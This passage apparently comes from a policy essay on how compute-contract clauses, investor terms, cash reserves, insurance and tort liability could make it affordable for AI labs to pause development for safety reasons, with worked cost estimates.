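A clause that lets a lab suspend payments during a pause needn't be expensive. Suppose a lab rents machines for $1 billion a month over five years and wants the right to suspend payment once, for six months. If the lab uses the clause and the supplier can rent the machines to others for 70% of the price, the supplier loses $1.8 billion. With a 10% chance that the lab uses the clause, a fair charge is $180 million, or 0.3% of the contract. If every lab would pause at once and leave the machines idle, the supplier's loss would be $6 billion, and a fair charge at the same 10% chance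 would be $600 million, or 1% of the contract.

Lenders would want more than the fair charge, because the supplier has to repay them every month whether or not the lab pays. They would also worry that a lab with too few customers might describe a slump as a safety pause. So the clause would need a trigger that the lab can't set off by itself, such as an evaluator's finding or a regulator's order. Many contracts already excuse a company from some duties when an event outside its control prevents it from meeting them. A voluntary pause wouldn't usually qualify, and even a government order may not excuse the lab from paying rent.

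Investors could similarly agree to extend a deadline by one day for each day of a confirmed safety pause. In the earlier example of a $10 billion payment that depends on finishing a model by 31 December, a month's pause would then cost the lab only a month's interest. Such a clause would cost the investor very little. The published terms don't include one, probably only because nobody asked for it, but the undisclosed milestones might.

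A lab could also set aside cash in advance to fund a pause. At the end of 2026, Anthropic had the roughly $46 billion it would have needed to survive six months without sales, but it had not reserved the money and could spend it all on chips. If shareholders expect a return of 10% a year and safe investments pay 4%, a $46 billion reserve costs them about $2.8 billion a year. A rival with no reserve could spend the same money on computing, so a lab is unlikely to hold one voluntarily. Regulators solved this problem for banks by requiring every bank to hold capital against losses.

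Food companies can buy insurance that pays for recalling a contaminated product. An insurer could in principle cover the sales a lab loses when it withdraws a model because evaluators found a dangerous flaw. The insurer would have almost no past cases to base a price on, and an insured lab might test less carefully before release.

### Making it costlier to carry on

Liability instead raises what a lab would have to pay after a disaster, which makes waiting look cheaper in comparison. Victims of an AI accident can already sue under ordinary law, usually by showing that the company was careless or its product defective. Amodei wants to keep that liability and opposes letting labs escape it merely by complying with new safety rules. Mowshowitz agrees but doubts that liability is enough, with good reason, because a bankrupt lab can pay only so much and some disasters would leave nobody to bring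 a suit.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a lab causes a smaller accident, the court would add punitive damages for the larger disaster that the same conduct might have caused. Suppose some careless conduct is 100 times more likely to cause $1 billion of harm than $20 trillion. The court would add a hundredth of $20 trillion, or $200 billion, to the $1 billion that the victims receive. A lab that expects to pay such damages has a financial reason to guard against the larger disaster.

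American courts would have trouble awarding that much. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages more than nine times the victims' loss will rarely be constitutional, and here they would be 200 times that loss. Juries would also have to estimate the odds of a disaster that has never happened.

A legislature could instead require insurance. American nuclear plants must carry private coverage, and if the damages from an accident exceed it, the owners of all the reactors contribute to the compensation, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Under a similar scheme for AI, each lab would help pay for its rivals' accidents, so it could lose money if a competitor skipped its tests. Each lab would then have a reason to want its competitors to slow down, and to report them to the authorities if they didn't.

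The nuclear scheme also caps the owners' liability, so they have no financial reason to fear harm beyond the cap. Labs would probably ask for the same protection, and a cap would weaken an AI scheme against the disasters that worry people most. Compulsory insurance could also shut out new labs, because insurers know least about a company that has never released a model.
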